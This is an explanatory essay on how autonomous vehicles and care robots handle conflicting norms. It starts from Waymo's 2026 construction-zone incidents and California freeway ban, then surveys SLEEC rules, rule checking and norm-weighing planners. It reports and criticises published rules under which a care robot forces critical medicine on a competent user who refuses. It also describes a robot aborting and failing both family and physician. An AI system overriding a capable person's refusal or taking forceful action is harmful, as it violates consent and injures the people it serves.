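In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past closure signs on freeway ramps in Phoenix and into planned roadworks. There were seven more such entries in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In the filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that in these seven cases the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Waymo began installing a correction on 16 June and started letting cars back onto freeways on 25 June.

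The problem came back in the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's regulator later singled out 5 November, when three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

On 6 November, the California Highway Patrol was using a traffic break, or rolling road block, to clear debris from Interstate 280. Patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which leaves the road ahead empty for the crew. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes how a driverless Waymo approached the line of waiting traffic, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. According to Rivers, it drove briefly onto the shoulder.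 An officer swerved in front of it, and the car went back into line.

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The ban covers its passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The department described an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said Waymo's cars had kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrections, Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). To return, Waymo must prove that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

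The department announced the ban on 17 November, and Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and noted that nobody was hurt on Highway 101. Eleven incidents in under six weeks are few for a company that gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week, but they happened after Waymo had installed a fix for the same problem. The department therefore had good reason to doubt that another quick update would be enough.

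Waymo then announced two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. One concerned the closed lanes. Waymo had not finished a software fix for these, so it kept the cars off freeways. The other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. A car would stop for an officer's signal but might then enter the junction without permission, as the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面) explains in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). The fault affected software from before a 17 September update, and Waymo had fixed it before filing the recall.

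Not all of this counts against fixed rules. The cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closures, which is a perception fault. An agent that weighed norms carefully would have made the same mistake with the same information.

The seven Bay Area entries in May had mixed causes. To the extent that the software's priorities were to blame, a rule for avoiding hazards clashed with one for staying out of closed lanes. The right ranking of these rules also changed with the stakes, since a priority that suits an ordinary road was wrong where swerving took the car towards workers. The autumn entries could have had either of these causes or a new one.

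The rolling road block looks most like an unwritten exception. Hogan, who was confused by the first one he met, points out that the police impose a temporary speed limit without posting it on a sign, and that other drivers still know to hang back. Normally, a gap beside slow traffic means a car may overtake. The gap was also a stand-in for the fact that mattered, which was whether the police were letting anyone through. If the software had not recognised the patrol cars, this was a perception fault too.

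The hand-signal recall seems to be an ordinary software fault. The car recognised the first signal, and a fixed rule could have kept it waiting until the officer waved it on. Even that rule would need an exception for an officer who walks away or disappears behind a lorry, a problem Hogan raises.

None of these incidents involved exploitation or people with different wishes. The evidence for those failures comes from attacks on occupied robotaxis and from defibrillators. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of Waymo's software consists of written rules, and a car that learned its behaviour from data could have a wrong priority that no engineer chose.

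### What fixed rules do well

California responded to these failures with another fixed rule. The ban on freeways makes no exception for an empty road or a passenger who is late for a flight. But Waymo could apply it at once, anybody can see whether a car obeys it, and it keeps the cars away from freeway workers even if the software never learns to recognise traffic cones.

Rules like this are easy to test. Engineers can simulate a school bus with flashing lights thousands of times and check that the car stays still each time. When a car breaks the rule, they know what it should have done and can look for the cause. Waymo decided on its school-bus correction on 30 October 2025 and had installed it in all 3,067 cars by 17 November. But tests can miss faults. Waymo traced this one to its software only after cars had begun to pass buses on public roads, so its checks before the release had missed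 it.

Fixed rules also treat people alike. Arnold and Scheutz observe that if a shop lets one customer jump the queue, others who see it may expect the same. If robotaxi staff could make exceptions as they saw fit, passengers who argued confidently might get help sooner than those too frightened to speak. Software that judged who looked hostile might make more mistakes about some groups than others, whereas a rule based on distance from the car applies the same way to whoever is standing there. However, people can be treated alike and still get different results. A hospital that asks every patient the same question about their defibrillator, and follows each answer, is as consistent as one that leaves every device on.

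Fixed rules also resist pressure and lies. A defibrillator does not respond to speech, so a greedy heir cannot talk it into switching off. Vanderelst and Winfield warned in 2018 that a robot's ability to make ethical decisions could itself give a bad actor a way to misuse it. Arnold and Scheutz reply that people can misuse a machine that has no norms just as easily, and that critics can at least find and challenge a judgement that a machine makes explicitly. This is a good answer to people who want robots to have no norms, but a weaker one to people who prefer fixed rules, because those are also explicit and are harder for a liar to exploit.

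A robotaxi cannot ignore everyone who gives it orders, because it has to obey the police. California's 2026 regulations let emergency officials send a company an electronic request to clear an area, and its cars must then leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A stranger would find such a request hard to fake. But when an officer at a junction has only hand signals to direct traffic, the car must still judge whether that person has the authority to give orders.

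Simple rules may also do well on average. Suppose a car always stays still when a person is in front of it, and this is the wrong choice in one of every 1,000 encounters. A car that judged each encounter separately might get that one right but misjudge two of the other 999. Following the rule would then lead to fewer mistakes, though not necessarily less harmful ones. Judging each encounter would be better if the two mistakes were needless blasts of the horn, but probably worse if they injured pedestrians, even though the rule sometimes leaves a passenger under attack.

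A better design should therefore keep a few limits that no passenger, caller or stranger can argue away, such as a ban on driving at people, and use judgement only within them. When the system departs from a simple rule, engineers should be able to replay the case, find the norm or fact that made the difference, and get the same result for anyone in the same position. If an exception depends on what someone says, the system should either check who is speaking or take only actions that would do little harm if the person were lying. Developers should also compare the new design with the rule it replaces, including on ordinary cases the rule already handles well, because a few new mistakes there could outweigh the gains in rare ones.

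## Writing norms as rules with exceptions

Engineers can trace a decision back to a norm only if the norm is written in a form that people can read and software can run. Since 2022, researchers at the University of York, the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy and elsewhere have developed one such form, the SLEEC rule, named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it can express. The basic pattern is "when A then B unless C", where A is an event, B is the machine's action and C is the condition for an exception. The exception can specify a different action and can have exceptions of its own.

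People make the moral choices in advance, and the machine carries them out without weighing anything itself, so a SLEEC rule is much like a fixed rule. The main differences are that a nurse or a lawyer can read and question the exceptions, and that software can check a set of rules for conflicts.

### From a principle to a rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, describe a five-stage process for writing these rules. Their example is a robot that helps people dress at home. It has cameras and voice recognition, and can open and close the curtains and call a support team.

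Users, carers, ethicists, lawyers and engineers first work together to list the principles that matter for this robot, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm. They take these principles from moral philosophy, the law, professional codes and local customs, without ranking them in advance.

Developers can't program "autonomy" into a robot directly, so they choose something observable to stand in for it, such as following the user's instructions or asking for assent. They then match each stand-in to something the robot can do. For example, voice recognition lets the robot take instructions, so a draft rule could be that the robot opens the curtains when the user asks. If the robot lacks an ability that a rule needs, the developers have to add it. Sometimes no set of abilities and rules will work together, and Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues argue in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic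 and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) that developers should then abandon the robot.

Next, the team looks for problems the draft rule could cause. Opening the curtains might expose a user who is undressed, so autonomy conflicts with privacy. The team decides that privacy matters more here and adds an exception that if the user is undressed, the robot refuses and explains why.

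In the last stage, the team examines the new version in the same way. A refusal could upset the user badly, so they add an exception to the exception that has the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed. They record that this helps the user's autonomy and mental health but somewhat reduces privacy. They repeat the process until nobody has further concerns.

The finished rule works rather badly for a calm user. A woman who knows she is undressed and wants sunlight anyway will get it only if she becomes highly distressed. The robot could instead remind her that she is undressed and ask whether to go ahead, as a soft paternalist would.

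### Which exception applies

A rule with two exceptions needs a precise account of which one applies. To provide this, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues translated such rules into classical logic in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (SLEEC, 2024). They read "X unless Y" as "if Y is false, then X", which leaves open what happens when Y is true. For example, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" does not rule out her joining remotely from Rome. In a SLEEC rule, the words "in which case" introduce the action for when Y is true.

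Suppose a rule has a trigger C₀ with a default action O₀, followed by exceptions with conditions C₁ to Cₙ and actions O₁ to Oₙ. The machine must take action Oᵢ when

C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cᵢ ∧ ¬Cᵢ₊₁

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The final exception has nothing after it, so it applies when all the conditions are true. Under this formula, each exception is an exception to the one before it and has no effect unless the earlier one applies too.

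*Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially the same formula. In its version of the curtain rule, the robot also warns a distressed user before it opens the curtains. The paper describes the active exception as "the last clause in the ordered sequence whose condition holds", but this wording matches the formula in only three of the four possible cases.

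| User who asks for open curtains | Last exception whose condition holds | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed and calm | Open | Open |
| Undressed and calm | Refuse and explain | Refuse and explain |
| Undressed and highly distressed | Warn and open | Warn and open |
| Dressed and highly distressed | Warn and open | Open without a warning |

Under the verbal description, the robot warns a user who is dressed and distressed, because distress is the last condition that holds. The formula applies the distress exception only if she is also undressed, so the robot follows the default and opens the curtains without warning her. The formula gives the better answer, because a dressed person needs no warning. In the 2022 version of the rule, the robot gave no warning, so both readings led to the same action.

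The two readings differ only in where the brackets go. In the formula, the distress exception is nested inside the undressed exception: open, unless undressed (refuse, unless distressed (warn and open)). In the verbal description, it applies to everything before it: (open, unless undressed (refuse)), unless distressed (warn and open). Troquard and colleagues mention the second bracketing in a footnote as a possible alternative.

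A needless warning does little harm, but the same ambiguity could matter more in a hospital. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for a robot that looks after diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. If a patient is not ready at mealtime, the robot reminds them to eat. If the patient is asleep, it wakes them gently, unless they are in REM sleep, in which case it lets them sleep and informs a nurse. As a final exception, the robot alerts the nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar).

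Under the formula, which their software uses, the robot sends this alert only if the patient is at risk, asleep and in REM sleep. A patient who is awake with falling blood sugar gets only a reminder to eat. If the last true exception took precedence, the robot would alert the nurse in every such case, which is presumably what most nurses would expect from reading the rule. De Sanctis and colleagues defend a similar ordering in a rule about exercise, where the robot checks for physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient. They say the robot's ordinary software, outside the SLEEC rules, should deal with severe problems.

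Two groups of researchers also seem to read the same rules differently. Calinescu and colleagues, whose group developed the main programming language for SLEEC rules, let the outermost exception take priority. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, ran a rule written in that language under the formula. The rule requires a firefighting drone to sound an alarm when its camera starts. If a person is nearby, the drone must fly home instead, unless the temperature is above 35 degrees, in which case the rule requires nothing. At 40 degrees with nobody nearby, the drone has no obligation on the first group's reading but must sound the alarm on the second's. A team that checked a rule with one group's tools and ran it with the other's could get behaviour it had not checked.

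Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists recommended the "unless" form, according to *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025). The form makes rules with several exceptions easier to read, but the ambiguity arises in those same rules. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) replaces "unless" with a chain of "if", "then" and "else". If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains; otherwise, if she is not highly distressed, it keeps them closed; otherwise it opens them. This makes the order unambiguous, though a rule with six exceptions would be tiring to read.

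### Deciding who counts as undressed

The curtain rule also depends on two vague words, "undressed" and "distressed". Assadi and Inverardi handle them with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. In their example, the user scores types of clothing by how dressed each makes her feel. A top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a nightgown 0.8 and a dress 1. The robot adds up the highest score from each type, so a second pair of socks adds nothing. She counts as dressed at 0.8 or more. A top and trousers come to 0.9, so the robot opens the curtains.

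These scores let the user, rather than the manufacturer, decide what the word means for her. Distress is harder to assess because the robot estimates it from her age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate, and a fever or climbing the stairs could produce the same signs. A robot that mistook a fever for distress would open the curtains on an undressed user who was calm, and a more exact number would not correct the mistake.

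### A user who refuses medicine

Townsend and colleagues (2025) applied SLEEC rules to a care robot whose user refuses medicine. Respect for her autonomy favours leaving her alone, but the duty to prevent harm favours giving her the medicine. To work out what the robot should do, they drew a decision ladder, a diagram that breaks a decision into steps.

The left side of the ladder goes up from a signal to a diagnosis. A timer goes off, the robot tells the user that her medicine is due, and she refuses. The robot then checks whether the medicine is critical to her health and how urgently she needs it. Townsend and colleagues give the top step to people, who predict the consequences of each option and decide which goal comes first before the robot goes into use. In the example, preventing harm comes first for critical medicine and autonomy comes first for everything else. The right side goes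 down from that decision to the tasks and movements that carry it out. The robot handles the lower steps on both sides.

The right side of the ladder ends in four outcomes. Townsend and colleagues wrote a rule in English for each, then combined the four into two rules in code.

| Refused medicine | Rule in English | Rule in code |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, high urgency | Give it and call support immediately | Give it and call support within 1 minute |
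| Critical, medium urgency | Wait 2 hours, then give it and call support | Give it and call support within 1 minute |
| Critical, low urgency | Wait 2 hours, then give it and call support | Give it and call support within 2 hours |
| Not critical, fewer than 10 refusals | Do not give it, and count the refusal | Count the refusal |
| Not critical, 10 refusals | Call support and restart the count | Call support and restart the count |

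The code contradicts the English for critical medicine of medium urgency. Its exception applies when "urgency<medium", which on a scale of low, medium and high covers only low. A user with a medium-urgency need therefore falls under the default and gets the medicine within a minute, instead of having two hours to change her mind or talk to a nurse. Changing the condition to "urgency<high" would correct this.

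The paper has smaller mismatches too. "Within 2 hours" sets a deadline, so the robot could give a low-urgency medicine after five minutes, although the English rule requires it to wait. The code for non-critical medicine counts refusals but does not forbid the robot to give the medicine, even though the language can express a prohibition. The paper also gives two accounts of what follows the tenth refusal. In one, the robot informs medical staff, which seems reasonable. In the other, a support team gives the user the medicine, so a tenth refusal of a vitamin tablet would be a reason to make her take it.

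More seriously, no rule requires the robot to check the user's decision-making capacity. A woman with diabetes might understand exactly what will happen without insulin and still refuse it. Because insulin is critical and urgent, the robot would have to give it to her within a minute, just as if she were delirious. The paper does not explain how the robot would overcome her refusal, but injecting an unwilling person generally takes force.

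Under the law on consent, however, a capable patient's refusal is binding even when the medicine is critical, so a nurse who followed the robot's rules with such a patient would be committing battery.

Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that a real case might call for an assessment of the user's mental state, and they do not claim that the choices in their example are morally right. They wanted to show how to get from a conflict to a rule, and they kept the example simple. A developer who copied these rules into a product would also leave out the assessment of the user's mental state.

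SLEEC rules can express the legal position fairly easily. When the user refuses a medicine, the robot does not give it and tells a nurse. The exception is when a clinician has found that the user lacks the capacity to make this decision, and the robot then calls a clinician to decide what is in her best interests. The robot cannot sense capacity, so a person has to make that finding. Under this rule, a more urgent medicine would make the robot call for help faster but would never lead it to use force.

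Borboni, Pedrazzi and Zanoletti, in *Normative-Aware Ontology for Assistive Robotics*, describe a design for home rehabilitation that comes closer to this. It ranks binding law above clinical protocols and blocks an action if the necessary consent is missing. In their example, a session that needs video cannot go ahead because the robot has no record of consent to video. This consent covers the use of personal data, not treatment, but a designer could put a refusal of medicine at the same level. A care plan that called for insulin then couldn't override the refusal.

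In their paper on the drone, De Sanctis and colleagues state that SLEEC rules reflect socially recognised norms and do not encode individual users' preferences. An individual's wish can still enter a rule as a condition. Their rehabilitation robot normally encourages a patient who complains of being tired, but it stays quiet if the patient has said they prefer to exercise in silence. Someone had to anticipate that preference and write a clause for it. In the medicine rules, the user's refusal triggers the rule but has no further influence if the medicine is critical.

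Townsend and colleagues published the medicine example before gathering any stakeholder input. They planned to interview experts, and for this robot they named doctors, nurses and carers. Elsewhere in the paper they mention patients, who seem the most likely to notice that the rules ignore a competent refusal. They want whoever makes the decision to imagine not knowing which position they will occupy, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Someone who might be the patient would have a strong reason to ask for a right to refuse.

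### Checking a set of rules

Once rules are in a formal language, software can look for pairs that a robot cannot obey together. Calinescu and colleagues give an example of such a pair for a home care robot. Under the first rule, when the robot finds somebody on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, but if the person does not assent, it must not call during that time. Under the second, it must call within two minutes when the smoke alarm sounds.

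Suppose a man falls at noon and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01. The smoke rule requires a call by 12:03, but the fall rule forbids one until 12:04. The toolkit SLEEC-TK finds such conflicts by translating the rules into a mathematical notation for timed events. A program called a model checker then searches the possible sequences of events for one in which the robot cannot comply with both rules. SLEEC-TK also finds redundant rules, which a robot would already obey by obeying another rule.

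Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calls to one minute. In the example, the robot could then call as soon as the alarm sounded. But this also weakens the man's refusal when there is no fire, because the robot could call after a minute whatever he wanted. An exception for smoke would resolve the conflict while overriding him less. It would also fit the reason for overriding him, which is that a fire may endanger other people.

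A different tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks all the rules together. It can detect when they allow something harmful or keep the robot from doing its job, and it identified the fall rule as too restrictive. One danger of that rule is that an unconscious man cannot assent, so the robot must not call for help for four minutes, and nothing requires it to call afterwards. The rule needs to distinguish refusal from a lack of response.

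These checks would not necessarily have caught the faults in the medicine rules. The one-minute limit for medium urgency does not clash with any other rule in the code, and the software does not compare the code with the English. LEGOS-SLEEC could have detected that the robot overrides a competent person's refusal, but only if somebody had listed this as forbidden. Anyone who thought to list it would probably have written the rule differently.

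Translation into logic has similar limits. In Troquard and colleagues' version of the curtain rule, the obligation to open the curtains and the obligation not to open them are separate symbols. If one rule required opening them and another required not opening them, a logic program would accept both obligations unless it included a statement that the robot can't do both. De Sanctis and colleagues add such statements to their model, for example that the robot must never have to open and close a door at the same time.

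Troquard and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a set of rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every set. This matters more for checking rules in advance than for obeying them, because by the time a robot has to act, it has usually determined from its sensors whether each condition is true and only has to look up the result.

Even rules that don't conflict have no effect if the robot doesn't follow them, so Getir Yaman and colleagues' 2025 work also covers verification. Their tools check whether a model of the robot's design complies with the rules. The check covers only what is in the model. If the model assumes that the robot can tell when a person is on the floor, a robot that mistakes a pile of laundry for a person could still pass.

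### Running the rules on a robot

Casadei and colleagues build the exceptions into the robot's program. Each task has a default version and a separate version for each exception. One component detects changes in the situation, such as the user getting undressed, and another switches to the version the rule requires. When the user next asks the robot to open the curtains, it runs whichever version is active.

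De Sanctis and colleagues keep the rules in a separate program called SLEEC@run.time. It monitors the robot's sensor data, works out which conditions hold and which actions the rules require, and sends those actions to the robot, overriding its planned ones. Developers can replace the rules while the robot is running without changing the rest of its software, so a hospital could add an exception the same day someone discovered it was needed.

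They tested the program 750 times with nine rules for the rehabilitation robot, each time setting the conditions at random, such as whether the patient was asleep or the room was too warm. The program responded as the rules required in every test. The required action arrived an average of 76.1 milliseconds after the conditions changed, and always within 104 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of that time, and most of the rest went on processing and passing messages between components.

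A patient would not notice a delay of 76 milliseconds. It would matter slightly more in traffic, since a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in that time. De Sanctis and colleagues generated artificial sets of up to 60 rules, with up to 20 clauses in each, and found that doubling the total number of clauses roughly quadrupled the evaluation time. The largest set they found in earlier research has 39 rules for a car, and a set of about that size took about 15 milliseconds to evaluate. Slow evaluation is therefore unlikely to keep SLEEC rules out of real machines.

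The 750 matches show that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules are right, because the researchers worked out the correct answers from those same rules. One of the nine rules appears to contain a reversed condition. If a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask for permission to keep the door open. As published, the rule has an exception under which the robot does nothing if it has not asked yet, so it would never ask. The exception was presumably meant for a robot that has already asked. This may be only a misprint, but if the program contained the same error, it would still have passed every test.

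The researchers also fed the conditions in directly, so the tests bypassed the robot's sensors. A demonstration on a humanoid robot covered only one rule, and that prototype could not yet handle the time limits that the medicine and fall rules depend on. Four academics who had published on SLEEC methods reviewed the nine rules and suggested improvements, but no patients or nurses took part in the review.

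### Exceptions that nobody has found

Townsend and colleagues concede in both papers that nothing guarantees a complete list of exceptions. Their process only lets people add new ones when they find a reason to. They cite the philosopher John Horty, who doubts that anyone could write a rule with every exception built in, or learn and use it if they did. They advise stopping when another round of refinement would not increase anyone's confidence in the rule.

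A team can reach that point and still have missed a case. For example, another rule for the dressing robot is to close the curtains before dressing the user, unless the robot is on the third floor or above. That exception is wrong for a user in a fourth-floor flat opposite an office block, because people in the offices could see in.

The robot cannot recognise such a case. De Sanctis and colleagues assume that the set of rules is complete, so they treat the robot as behaving ethically whenever no rule is triggered. They accept that with an incomplete set it could do something unacceptable that no rule corrects. The program that enforces the rules could not distinguish this from a situation in which nothing was wrong.

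When an exception is missing, the machine follows the default, so the default deserves at least as much care as the exceptions. The curtain rule's default is to do as the user asks, so a forgotten exception usually results in an open curtain, which somebody can close. For critical medicine, the default is to override the user, so forgetting an exception, such as the one for a capable patient who refuses, can lead to a forced injection.

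## Agents that choose between conflicting norms

A SLEEC rule can settle a conflict between norms only if someone foresaw the conflict and wrote an exception for it. An agent that faces any other conflict must either stop or work out which norm to break.

### Why stopping is not enough

In *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (2015), van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues describe a robot in a care facility. The patient's family want it to leave the room as soon as they come in, and the physician wants it to hold a device as soon as he asks. When the family come in just as the physician asks, the robot aborts its program and does neither.

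They call an agent weakly compliant if it obeys the norms at every step, not counting steps where it aborts, and strongly compliant if it obeys them at every step, including those. The care robot is weakly compliant, although it has let down both the family and the physician.

In van Riemsdijk and colleagues' formal model, the agent follows its ordinary plan as long as the plan obeys the norms. If the plan would break a norm, the agent takes any other action that obeys them all, which may just be waiting. It aborts only when no action would obey every norm. This happens if a norm requires something impossible, if one norm requires what another forbids, or if two norms require different actions at the same moment. They proved that an agent is strongly compliant exactly when it always has an action that obeys every norm.

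They also proved that any agent can comply strongly with norms that only forbid things, because it can always wait. If a robotaxi's only relevant norm forbids it to move while somebody stands close, it complies strongly by sitting still for six minutes while a man punches its windows. It fails its passenger because no norm requires it to help the passenger. Sifakis (2026) argues more generally in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that constraints prevent bad outcomes but do not ensure progress, so an agent also needs goals.

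Suppose the operator adds a duty to take passengers out of danger, and the car has no safe way round the man. The two norms now conflict. A car that aborts is still weakly compliant, but no action could make it strongly compliant, so it needs a way to choose.

An agent can sometimes avoid such a conflict by planning ahead. The model of van Riemsdijk and colleagues checks only the next step, which saves computing time but means the agent can get into conflicts it could have avoided. For example, a car that stops close behind a lorry may obey every norm at that moment, but it has no room to steer away if an attacker appears.

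### Scoring whole plans

The agent in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) compares complete plans. The agent's designers list the available actions, with the conditions, effects and duration of each. They also give every goal a value and every norm a penalty for breaking it. A program then generates the action sequences that achieve at least one goal, and scores each by adding the values of the goals achieved and subtracting the penalty for each violation. The agent picks a plan with the highest score.

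In their example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and setting up a survivors' camp is worth 18. Building a shelter too soon after a shock costs 5 each time, and failing to stop the water supply promptly after detecting poison costs 10. The program finds three plans:

| Plan | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital only | 25 | 25 |
| Hospital and camp, breaking the shelter norm twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 | 33 |
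| Hospital and camp, breaking no norm | 25 + 18 | 43 |

The best plan breaks no norms. If it were unavailable, the agent would break the shelter norm twice rather than give up the camp, as long as the penalty for each violation was below 9. Above 9, it would pursue only the hospital.

Shams and colleagues proved that their program finds all the valid plans and no invalid ones. They describe the program as a proof of concept, and it cannot yet make a new plan when something interrupts the old one.

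Their definition of a plan also excludes doing nothing, because every plan must achieve at least one goal. Suppose an agent's only goal is worth 10, and the only way to reach it breaks a norm with a penalty of 50. That plan scores −40, but the agent carries it out because it has no other plan. This is the opposite of the robotaxi's fault, and a designer could correct it by including inaction as a plan that scores 0.

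### Keeping penalties apart from speed

In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) describe a self-driving car that moves around a small grid of streets and receives 1 to 3 penalty points for each traffic rule it breaks. The program adds up the penalty points and the time for each plan but does not combine them into a single score. In non-emergency mode it minimizes penalty points first and then time, and in emergency mode it reverses that order.

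On one trip, the emergency plan took 30 units of time and incurred 15 penalty points, because the car entered a street marked "Do not enter" and exceeded the speed limit on all four stretches of road. The non-emergency plan, which included a stop for a school bus, took 67 units of time and incurred no penalty points.

In an emergency, the program puts speed first and uses penalties only to choose between equally fast plans. It would choose a plan that took 30 time units and incurred 15 penalty points over one that took 31 units and broke no rules. Tummala and Inclezan therefore set a much higher penalty, such as 50 points, for breaking a rule about pedestrians or school buses, and the program rejects any plan that incurs it, even in an emergency. The car's controllers can relax this ban for dilemmas in which every option harms somebody.

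The ban covers only the rules that someone has put on the protected list. In one scenario, pedestrians are crossing at the next junction, and the car drives on without stopping under an earlier version of the framework, which looked only for the plan with the fewest steps. Under the new version, the car stops, but it approaches the junction at 85 miles an hour on a street with a limit of 25. The speed limit was not on the list, although driving that fast plainly endangers pedestrians.

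Tummala and Inclezan tested the framework on 14 scenarios in which an agent moves between rooms and 13 in which it drives. Planning took less than half a second in the room scenarios and between about 4 and 19 seconds in the driving ones. Planning at the driving speeds could be fast enough during a six-minute attack, but it is too slow when a child runs into the road.

### Costs that depend on chance

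The planners described so far treat the result of every action as certain. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, use a model that gives the probability of each result. Every norm has a weight. At each step the agent may keep a norm or suspend it, and suspending it adds a penalty equal to its weight. The program multiplies possible penalties by their probabilities and finds the course of action with the lowest expected total. Penalties are discounted by 1 percent for each step into the future.

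They tested this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. The weights were 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting the person, 200 for avoiding damage to itself, and 40,000 for not letting the person get injured.

When the robot finds a puddle that would damage it, it waits three steps for the water to dry. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98, or about 3, compared with 200 for vacuuming the puddle. Waiting does not remove broken glass, and at each step the person has a 12.5 percent chance of walking into the room where it lies. Leaving the glass for a single step therefore carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000, or 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage to itself.

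In the last scenario the robot can warn the person, who is probably on the phone. The expected penalty for interrupting is about 4, and the penalty for leaving the floor dirty forever is 100. Warning the person and leaving the glass therefore has a total penalty of about 104, less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up.

This result depends on the 1 percent discount. With a discount of half a percent, a permanently dirty floor would count for 200 instead of 100, bringing the total to about 204, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced the discount to keep endless sums finite, and they accept that counting future wrongs less is debatable. A committee that carefully agreed on the four weights could easily overlook the discount.

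The method's computing time also grows exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms can be kept or suspended in 16 combinations at each step, while 39, the size of the largest set of SLEEC rules for a car mentioned earlier, would allow about 550 billion. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest looking for shortcuts that pick out the norms likely to matter. Their robot also had exact values for every probability, which no robotaxi has.

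### An invented example: the blocked robotaxi

The numbers in this example are invented. A man is standing against the front of a robotaxi with one passenger inside. The car can stay still or push slowly forward.

The norm "Do not endanger a person nearby" has a weight of 100, and pushing forward always breaks it. "Take the passenger out of danger" has a weight of *W*, and staying breaks it only if the man is an attacker, which has a probability of *p*. The expected penalty for staying is therefore *W* × *p*, and the car pushes forward if this is more than 100. The table gives this penalty in brackets.

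| Weight of the passenger norm (*W*) | *p* = 1% | *p* = 20% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Stay (0.6) | Stay (12) | Stay (30) | Stay (54) |
| 150 | Stay (1.5) | Stay (30) | Stay (75) | Push (135) |
| 300 | Stay (3) | Stay (60) | Push (150) | Push (270) |
| 1,000 | Stay (10) | Push (200) | Push (500) | Push (900) |

With a weight of 60, the car stays even if the man is certainly an attacker, but with a weight of 300 it pushes forward once the probability that he is one passes one third. Two companies that agree on every fact about the man could therefore program their cars to act differently by choosing different weights.

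The probability matters as much as the weight. The imaginary detector from the discussion of fixed rules flags about 100 innocent people for every attacker. A flagged man has about a 1 percent chance of being an attacker, so the car should stay, whichever row of the table applies.

Now suppose the passenger calls for help, as nine in ten passengers would if they were under attack and one in a hundred would if the car had flagged an innocent person. There would be about nine calls about attackers for every ten about innocent people, so a call raises the probability of an attack from 1 to 47 percent. With a weight of 300, the car now pushes forward. The call is evidence about the man outside as well as a wish, and a car that cannot take it into account lacks some of the best information available. But if passengers called in five of every hundred innocent cases, through panic or mischief, the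 probability would reach only 15 percent and the car would stay where it is.

The car might do better to reverse away than to stay or push forward. Suppose reversing has a 5 percent chance of hurting somebody, such as a man holding on to the bonnet, which gives it an expected harm of 5. If *W* is 300, reversing is better than staying once the chance of an attack passes about 1.7 percent, and pushing forward is never the best choice. Engineers might therefore help passengers more by giving the car a safe way to reverse than by arguing over whether *W* should be 150 or 300.

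### Ranking norms instead of weighing them

If norms are weighted, enough small violations can outweigh a serious one. Designers who find this unacceptable can rank the norms instead. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi et al., 2019) takes this approach for the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy.

A rulebook contains a set of rules and an order of priority. Each rule comes with a measure of how badly a given path for the car would break it. To choose between two paths, the software compares them on the highest-priority rule and moves down to the next only if they tie. The rulebook may leave some rules unranked against each other, for example if nobody has decided whether a smooth ride matters more than a punctual one. Engineers can rank them later without undoing earlier priorities.

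Xiao and colleagues (2021) built a controller on a similar principle in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*. It tries to satisfy all the rules and, if it can't, relaxes the least important ones first.

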